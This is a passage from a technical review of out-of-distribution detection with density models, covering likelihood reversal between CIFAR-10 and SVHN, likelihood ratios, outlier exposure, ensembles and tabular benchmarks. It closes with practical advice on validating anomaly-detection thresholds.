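The kernel estimate places a small bump of probability on each training example and sums them. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model does much better than the other two, but on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it is close to chance for similar images and does worse than a single Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that it was too small or badly tuned for 200 classes. Whatever the reason, the choice of density model clearly matters even when the features are fixed. The comparison with pixels is less controlled, because the diffusion model used a fully connected network and the features came from a classifier trained on labels.

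This comparison covers only images. Li and colleagues also tested BART, a text model that they used to classify pairs of sentences. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pairs, it also accepted about 95% of pairs from an unfamiliar collection based on image captions. But that test measures uncertainty about the label, not the probability of the text, so it does not show whether text models assign higher probability to simple inputs. The entropy identity also holds for discrete data, so low-entropy text could in principle cause the same reversal.

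### Information that the density leaves out

A model whose density ranks house numbers wrongly may still contain the information needed to detect them. Bomatter and colleagues looked for it in the noise vector that their continuous flow computes for each image. For a perfect model, the 3,072 values of this vector behave like independent draws from N(0, 1) whenever the image comes from the training distribution. They tested the two halves of this statement separately:

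- The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted values with what a normal distribution would produce. It detects a wrong mean, spread or shape.
- The second statistic takes the strength of each frequency in the vector and divides the standard deviation of these strengths by their mean. For independent Gaussian noise the result is about 1, and patterns among neighbouring values push it higher.

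They converted each statistic to its percentile among held-out images from the training distribution and used the larger percentile as the score. The AUROCs below are in per cent, and both columns use the same flow.

| Training images | OOD images | Likelihood | Test of the noise vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6 | 67.1 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9 | 98.6 |
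| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8 | 91.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9 | 99.6 |

The flow had evidently treated house numbers differently from photographs, but the difference didn't show in the density. A Gaussian log-density depends only on the sum of the squared values, so it doesn't reflect their order or any pattern among them.

Wang and colleagues had already reached 95% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN in 2020 with a similar autocorrelation test that used only their single Gaussian. Low-level differences are enough to separate these two datasets, so a detector such as the flow can pass the usual benchmark without recognizing what the pictures show.

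The noise vectors also contain traces of the architecture. Large areas of plain background remained visible in them, for both CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, and caused false alarms. Bomatter and colleagues think the likely cause is their network, a U-Net, which processes an image at several resolutions with convolutions. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar traces, in the form of edges, in the noise vectors of coupling-layer flows, so both kinds of flow show such effects.

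### A bias shared by different models

All of this rules out coupling layers as a necessary cause. It does not follow that inductive bias is unimportant, since different models can share a bias. The single Gaussian shows what that bias might be. Its log-density can be written as a sum over colour values, with each value predicted from the ones before it:

log p(x) = Σᵢ [−½ log(2πsᵢ²) − eᵢ² / (2sᵢ²)]

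Here eᵢ is the error of the best linear prediction and sᵢ is the typical size of that error in the training data. This has the same form as a hidden value's contribution in a coupling layer, except that the margin sᵢ is fixed. If every error in a simple image is half its usual size, each term rises by 3/8 of a nat on average. The total over 3,072 values is 1,152 nats, the same as in the first example. So the calculation applies to any unusually predictable image, whatever its contrast.

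Deep models can gain even more from the same image. A coupling layer or PixelCNN++ computes the margin from the surrounding pixels, and photographs contain enough clear sky and blank wall for it to learn to use a narrow margin where the surroundings are smooth. If the margin halves along with the errors, the gain is ln 2 per value, or 2,129 nats. This equals the entire entropy difference from the Gaussian example, and KL(Q ‖ p) is now zero. A more flexible model can therefore make the reversal worse, because it applies what it learned from the smooth parts of photographs to images that are smooth throughout.

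The low entropy of house-number images sets the maximum size of the reversal, and the way a model generalises determines how close it comes to that maximum. Nearly every model in this comparison generalises by predicting parts of an image from other parts, which works on raw pixels for almost any picture. This behaviour is due at least as much to the pixel format, and to a score that adds up thousands of small prediction errors, as to the architecture.

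The narrow claim that flows fail because of their coupling layers does not hold, since these layers are one way of implementing a bias that many models have. The evidence strengthens the broader claim about inductive bias, but it leaves architecture a smaller role than Kirichenko and colleagues suggested. A specific design seems to change the ranking mainly when the difference in simplicity is moderate, as with clothes and digits, where changing the mask was enough. No mask that they tried ranked faces above house numbers.

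The likelihood should then do little to separate datasets that are similarly simple. Wang and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 and used the CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with it as OOD images. Both datasets come from the same larger collection, so their low-level statistics are similar while their content differs. The likelihood had an AUROC of 49% with PixelCNN++, 56% with the single Gaussian, and 51% and 59% with the two VAEs. The reversal disappeared, but the likelihood could barely detect the OOD images. Testing the smaller VAE's reconstruction errors for autocorrelation instead gave an AUROC of 84%.

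## What anomaly detectors assume, and where the assumption enters

Training a density model does not give an image's subject more weight than its texture. A detector that outperforms likelihood on datasets as similar as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 must get information about which features matter from another source, and that source also determines which anomalies the detector will miss.

### A second model for the background

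*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) models what the detector should ignore. It treats each input as a background part and a semantic part that are independent of each other. In bacterial DNA, one of the paper's test cases, the background includes the overall share of the bases G and C, which strongly affects the likelihood but is a poor guide to whether a sequence comes from an unfamiliar kind of bacterium.

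They train one model on the original data. Then they replace a random fraction μ of the values in each training input with random ones, and train a second model, p₀, on the damaged copies. The damage breaks up meaningful structure, such as the outline of a shoe, but leaves much of the background intact. The score is

log p(x) − log p₀(x)

If both models give the background the same density, it cancels in the likelihood ratio, and only the semantic part contributes. Suppose a photograph has a negative log-likelihood of 10,600 bits under the main model and 10,700 under the background model, while a house number has 7,300 and 7,250. Under the main model alone, the house number's log-likelihood is 3,300 bits higher than the photograph's. The log-likelihood ratio is 100 bits for the photograph and −50 for the house number, so it ranks them correctly.

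For a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the ratio raised the AUROC from 8.9% to 99.4%. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain the success of such ratios in terms of entropy. With P as the training distribution and Q as the OOD distribution, the average score of P exceeds that of Q by

[KL(P ‖ p₀) − KL(P ‖ p)] − [KL(Q ‖ p₀) − KL(Q ‖ p)]

The entropies of P and Q cancel, so simple images no longer score higher just because they are simple. The remaining terms measure how much better the main model fits each distribution than the background model does.

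The choice of μ decides what counts as background. At μ = 0 the two models are trained on the same data, and if they are identical the score is zero for every input. At μ = 1 the damaged copies are pure noise, p₀ is uniform, and the score ranks inputs exactly as the plain likelihood does. Choosing a value in between takes either some examples of outliers or a guess about them. (The complexity-corrected score has the same form, with a compressor in place of p₀.)

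The likelihood ratio fails when the anomaly is in the part that cancels out. For example, a cut in the weave of a carpet is a fault in local texture. Subtracting the log-likelihood of a background model that captures local texture well helps with house numbers, but here it may remove the signal an inspector needs.

### Example outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train on real outliers. For a classifier with K classes, they add a second term to the usual loss:

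E_in[−log p(y|x)] + α · E_out[−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k|x′)]

The first average is over labelled training images and the second over the example outliers. The second term is smallest when the classifier gives an outlier the same probability, 1/K, for every class. With ten classes, this minimum is 2.30 nats. If the classifier instead gives one class 91% and the others 1% each, the term is 4.15 nats. After training, the detector flags any input for which no class gets a high probability.

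The same idea applies to density models, where training adds a penalty whenever an outlier's log-likelihood isn't at least a set margin below a training image's. Hendrycks and colleagues used this to reduce the reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and Kirichenko and colleagues did something similar when they trained flows against a second dataset. But it doesn't always help. In *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022) found that a RealNVP's AUROC fell from about 78% to 74% when they trained it against samples of the outliers.

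To measure how outlier exposure affects a classifier, Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with a set of varied photographs as outliers. Exposure improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes, but not on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits look so unlike the photographs in the outlier set.

They then tested both networks on images of CIFAR-10's classes that came from other collections or had damage such as blur, snow or compression. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% on these milder shifts, and also lowered it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues blame the training, which pushes the network to be uncertain over a large and varied set of inputs. The network can then also be uncertain about an aeroplane photographed by a different camera.

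Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the use. A hospital that buys a new scanner probably wants its classifier to keep working on the new images, so a detector that flags every change would be a nuisance. People who collect example outliers make this decision implicitly, because they don't have to write down beforehand which changes are harmless.

### Features from an earlier task

Many detectors work on features from a pretrained network, as Kirichenko and colleagues' flow did with EfficientNet. A common version measures the distance to the nearest class centre:

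d(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the feature vector, μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance of the training features. Before anyone considered anomalies, training on the earlier task had already determined which differences between inputs would produce different features.

Industrial inspection suits this approach. MVTec AD, a standard benchmark, contains photographs of manufactured objects and materials, and the detector trains only on photographs of flawless ones. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) fitted a flow to features of these photographs from a pretrained network and thresholded its likelihood. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for MVTec AD and five of the other image and text datasets they tried, all from the public benchmark suite ADBench.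 The last column gives the best AUROC among six other neural detectors on the same features.

| Features of | Flow likelihood | Best of the other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3 | 94.1 |
| FashionMNIST | 94.6 | 93.8 |
| MVTec AD | 91.0 | 88.7 |
| AG News | 75.9 | 72.5 |
| SVHN | 58.4 | 57.7 |
| IMDB reviews | 50.1 | 54.0 |

The flow is the same kind of model in every row, but its AUROC ranges from 95% to chance. In ADBench's version of CIFAR-10, one class is normal and the others supply the anomalies, which suits features from a network trained to classify objects. In the IMDB film reviews, the negative reviews are the anomalies. All seven detectors score between 47% and 54% there, so the flow is unlikely to be the cause. Engineers routinely train sentiment classifiers on features of this sort, so the features probably do encode sentiment, but the differences in sentiment are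 small compared with the variation in subject and style.

Features learned from ImageNet detect product flaws better than one might expect, given that no ImageNet label means "scratched". Networks trained to name objects in photographs learn to respond to edges and textures, and little besides the flaws varies on a production line because the camera and lighting hardly change. But Li and colleagues point out that engineers design image classifiers to ignore changes in position, lighting and similar factors. The features may therefore suppress the information needed to reject bottles whose labels sit a few millimetres too low.

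The failure was starker in a small experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then used distances between its features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, where 50% is chance. The training had not required the network to separate cats from dogs, and their features overlapped almost entirely.

Bigger networks learn more kinds of difference, so this problem shrinks with scale, but slowly. To estimate how much remained, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD images, though no real detector could train on the out-of-distribution images it will face. Even with features from the largest network they tried, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below 100%. They call this shortfall irreducible,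 which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. Still, actual detectors did considerably worse than the linear classifier.

A detector can also do well because its network saw the outliers during pretraining, which amounts to unplanned outlier exposure. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from the larger collection ImageNet-21K, and Li and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting those images, although the networks' ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

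### Disagreement between models

Ensembles seem to need none of this. If many densities fit the training data equally well but differ elsewhere, then one could train several and flag the inputs on which they differ. Choi and colleagues turned this into a score in 2018:

E[log p_θ(x)] − Var[log p_θ(x)]

The mean and variance are over the models in the ensemble, and a low score marks an input as unfamiliar. Choi and colleagues reported that the score separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs with Glow. But when Ren and colleagues tried it on images of clothes and digits with five PixelCNN++ models, the AUROC was only 22%.

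Some arithmetic suggests why subtracting the ensemble's variance is unreliable. In the 2018 experiments, log-densities were about 2,300 nats higher for house numbers than for fresh CIFAR-10 photographs. To offset that difference, the variance in log-density across models must be 2,300 greater for a house number than for a photograph. If the models agree on photographs, their log-densities for a house number must have a standard deviation of at least 48 nats, and ensembles are not guaranteed to disagree that much.

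*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* drops the mean and scores only the disagreement. It keeps a sample of M decoders, the half of a VAE that turns latent values into images. The sampling procedure, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, visits decoder parameters roughly in proportion to how well they explain the data, weighted by a prior. For a new input x, each model gets a weight equal to its share of the total density, and the score is

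D(x) = 1 / Σₘ wₘ², where wₘ = p(x|θₘ) / Σₖ p(x|θₖ)

D is M when all the models give x the same density and close to 1 when one model accounts for nearly all of the total. A low D marks the input as OOD, on the reasoning that an input that would change one's beliefs about the parameters must be unlike the data already seen. The paper reports significantly better detection than earlier methods on common benchmarks.

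The score is very sensitive to small differences in log-density. If five models' log-densities are spaced 1 nat apart, D is about 2.1 out of a possible 5. If they are spaced 10 nats apart, D is almost 1, even though 10 nats is a tiny fraction of the roughly 7,200 needed to encode a small colour photograph.

Adding the same amount to every model's log-density leaves D unchanged. This helps when all the models assign extra log-density to simple images, because the extra cancels. But it also prevents the score from detecting a mistake that all the models make to the same degree. If every network learned to predict a pixel from its neighbours, they may all agree closely on an image of a house number, in which case D will be high.

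Kirichenko and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that ensemble detection depends heavily on the bias the members share. If the members were drawn evenly from all the densities that tie on the training likelihood, nothing would make them agree about new photographs and disagree about house numbers. The architecture and the prior have to create that pattern by ruling out most of the tied densities, but if they rule out too many, the members will agree about house numbers too.

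More data doesn't help either. Li and colleagues note that uncertainty about a Bayesian model's parameters vanishes as the training set grows, and the disagreement vanishes with it, although unfamiliar inputs still exist. When they trained a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks on ImageNet features, adding training examples made it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single network. The experiment concerns uncertainty about labels, but the argument applies to parameters of any kind.

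### Tables of measurements

Plain likelihood has done much better on tabular data, such as medical readings or records of network traffic. Kim and colleagues tested it on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, to avoid any suspicion of picking favourable ones. They trained a flow called NICE, whose coupling layers shift values but don't scale them, on half of the normal records. They tested it on the other half plus all the anomalies, and repeated this ten times. They compared it with 13 other detectors, six classical and seven based on neural networks.

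| Detector | Mean AUROC (%) | Average rank | Ninth or lower (% of datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, plain likelihood | 85.75 | 3.74 | 6 |
| DRL (neural network) | 83.63 | 5.04 | 9 |
| ICL (neural network) | 82.08 | 5.70 | 26 |
| Local outlier factor (compares neighbours) | 81.69 | 6.11 | 26 |
| Isolation forest (random splits) | 80.14 | 6.23 | 21 |

The flow has the best mean and the best average rank. Applying the typicality test, a correction designed for images, lowered the same flow's average to 81.84%. RealNVP can represent more complicated densities than NICE but scored slightly lower, at 84.80%.

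For each method, Kim and colleagues tried a range of settings and kept the one with the highest AUROC averaged over the same 47 datasets. This requires knowing which test records are anomalies, so a user without labelled anomalies could not do it. This way of choosing settings probably doesn't explain the flow's lead, because they did the same for every tunable rival, and the flow gained little when they chose settings separately for each dataset. Its mean AUROC rose by 1.2 points to 86.9%, while DRL's rose by 2.3 points to 86.0%. The flow's lead is modest, but it seems fairly robust to the choice of settings.

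Kim and colleagues also counted how often the likelihood fails in the "counterintuitive" way familiar from images. They define such a failure as a case where the share of rival methods that beat the flow exceeds β and the smallest lead among those methods exceeds γ. They set β between 8/13 and 12/13 and γ between 30 and 60 percentage points, and found no such failures.

This count doesn't tell us much. 

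A single rival with nearly the same AUROC as the flow can keep a failure from being counted. If the flow scored 10%, twelve rivals scored 95% and the last scored 10.1%, the smallest lead would be 0.1 points and the definition would not be met. Kim and colleagues checked that using the average or largest lead instead would change nothing. But no rival led the flow by more than 16.6 points on any tabular dataset, so none of these datasets could have met a 30-point threshold, whichever lead was used.

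On the yeast dataset, the flow's AUROC is 46.5%, below chance. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a hard dataset, since only seven of the 13 other detectors beat the flow, one of them by 0.02 points, and eight of the 13 are also below chance. That explanation is reasonable for comparing detectors, but the typicality test, which also flags densities that are too high, improved the AUROC on yeast by about 8%. This suggests that some anomalies in yeast get unusually high densities, and the definition leaves those out.

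The flow fell below 50% on only one of the 47 datasets and below 60% on five, so full reversals like those seen with house numbers are evidently rare in this benchmark.

In an earlier and seemingly less favourable result, Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on two particle-physics datasets, using one class of event as training data and the other as OOD, and got AUROCs from 71% to 88%. They stressed how much the likelihoods of the two classes overlapped. Kim and colleagues object that any AUROC below 100% implies some overlap, and that without other detectors for comparison, the overlap may only mean that the classes are hard to separate. The two sets of results are compatible, because the physics scores are within the range of the 47 datasets and in both studies the likelihood usually ranks the pairs correctly, though far from perfectly.

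Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between tabular data and images to dimension and correlation. Most ADBench datasets have fewer than 100 features, while a small colour image has 3,072 values. They prove that if the values are independent and each gives anomalies a higher log-likelihood on average, the total advantage grows in proportion to the number of values. When they reduced images to fewer independent components, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SVHN rose from 8% with 1,024 components to 35% with 30.

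Yet 35% is still a reversal, and low dimension can't be the whole explanation. In the Gaussian example, when the anomalies are half as spread out as the training data in every direction, the exact density has an AUROC of 29.5% in one dimension, 10.4% in four and 2.0% in ten. When they are twice as spread out, the AUROC in ten dimensions is 98.0%. Since the likelihood can fail or succeed with ten features, its success on tables may be due in good part to the kind of anomalies they contain. Faults and frauds often produce extreme values, which get low densities.

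The evidence on correlation is weaker. Kim and colleagues compute the ratio of each dataset's intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions the data vary in, to its number of features. This ratio is at most 2% for their four image datasets and often far higher for tabular ones. It is below one half in 82% of the 28 tabular datasets where the flow did not finish in the top two. They don't report the share for the other 19, which is needed to show that a low ratio hurts the flow. They also exclude genomic data, where thousands of strongly correlated features might cause the same problem as in images.

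### Before trusting a threshold

Anyone using a likelihood threshold should first write down which changes should raise an alarm and which should pass. On a bottling line, cracks and missing caps might raise an alarm, while a new lamp or a slightly different shade of glass might pass. They should also specify the input format, because the ranking of inputs by likelihood can depend on it.

The test set then needs examples from both groups, with a separate result for each kind of change, because an average can hide a kind that the detector never catches. The engineer should hold out at least one kind when choosing any settings. Otherwise, the test will only show that the detector can find the anomalies it was tuned for.

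Even when no anomalies are available, it is worth taking a few minutes to blur some normal images, or lower their contrast, and check the density the model assigns them. If the density goes up, a smeared lens will make every bottle look more normal than before. A plot of the scores will also show the damaged images above the normal ones, where a threshold that flags only low scores would miss them.

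It also helps to run a single Gaussian and a nearest-neighbour method on the same data. If they do as well as the flow, the flow isn't contributing much. Retraining with a different architecture or different features tests whether a ranking depends on the model. Changing only the random seed isn't enough, because the shared bias remains. It also helps to check the training data for anomalies. On three of the tabular datasets, raising the share of anomalies in the training set from 1% to 5% lowered the AUROC of Kim and colleagues' flow by between 2 and 4 points.

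Small test sets support only modest claims. A detector that catches all 50 test anomalies of one kind could still miss nearly 6% of anomalies of that kind in use, at the 95% confidence level, and that figure applies only if future anomalies come from the same source. Held-out normal data can establish the false alarm rate but not the detection rate, so a user who has no anomalies to test with should report only the false alarm rate.
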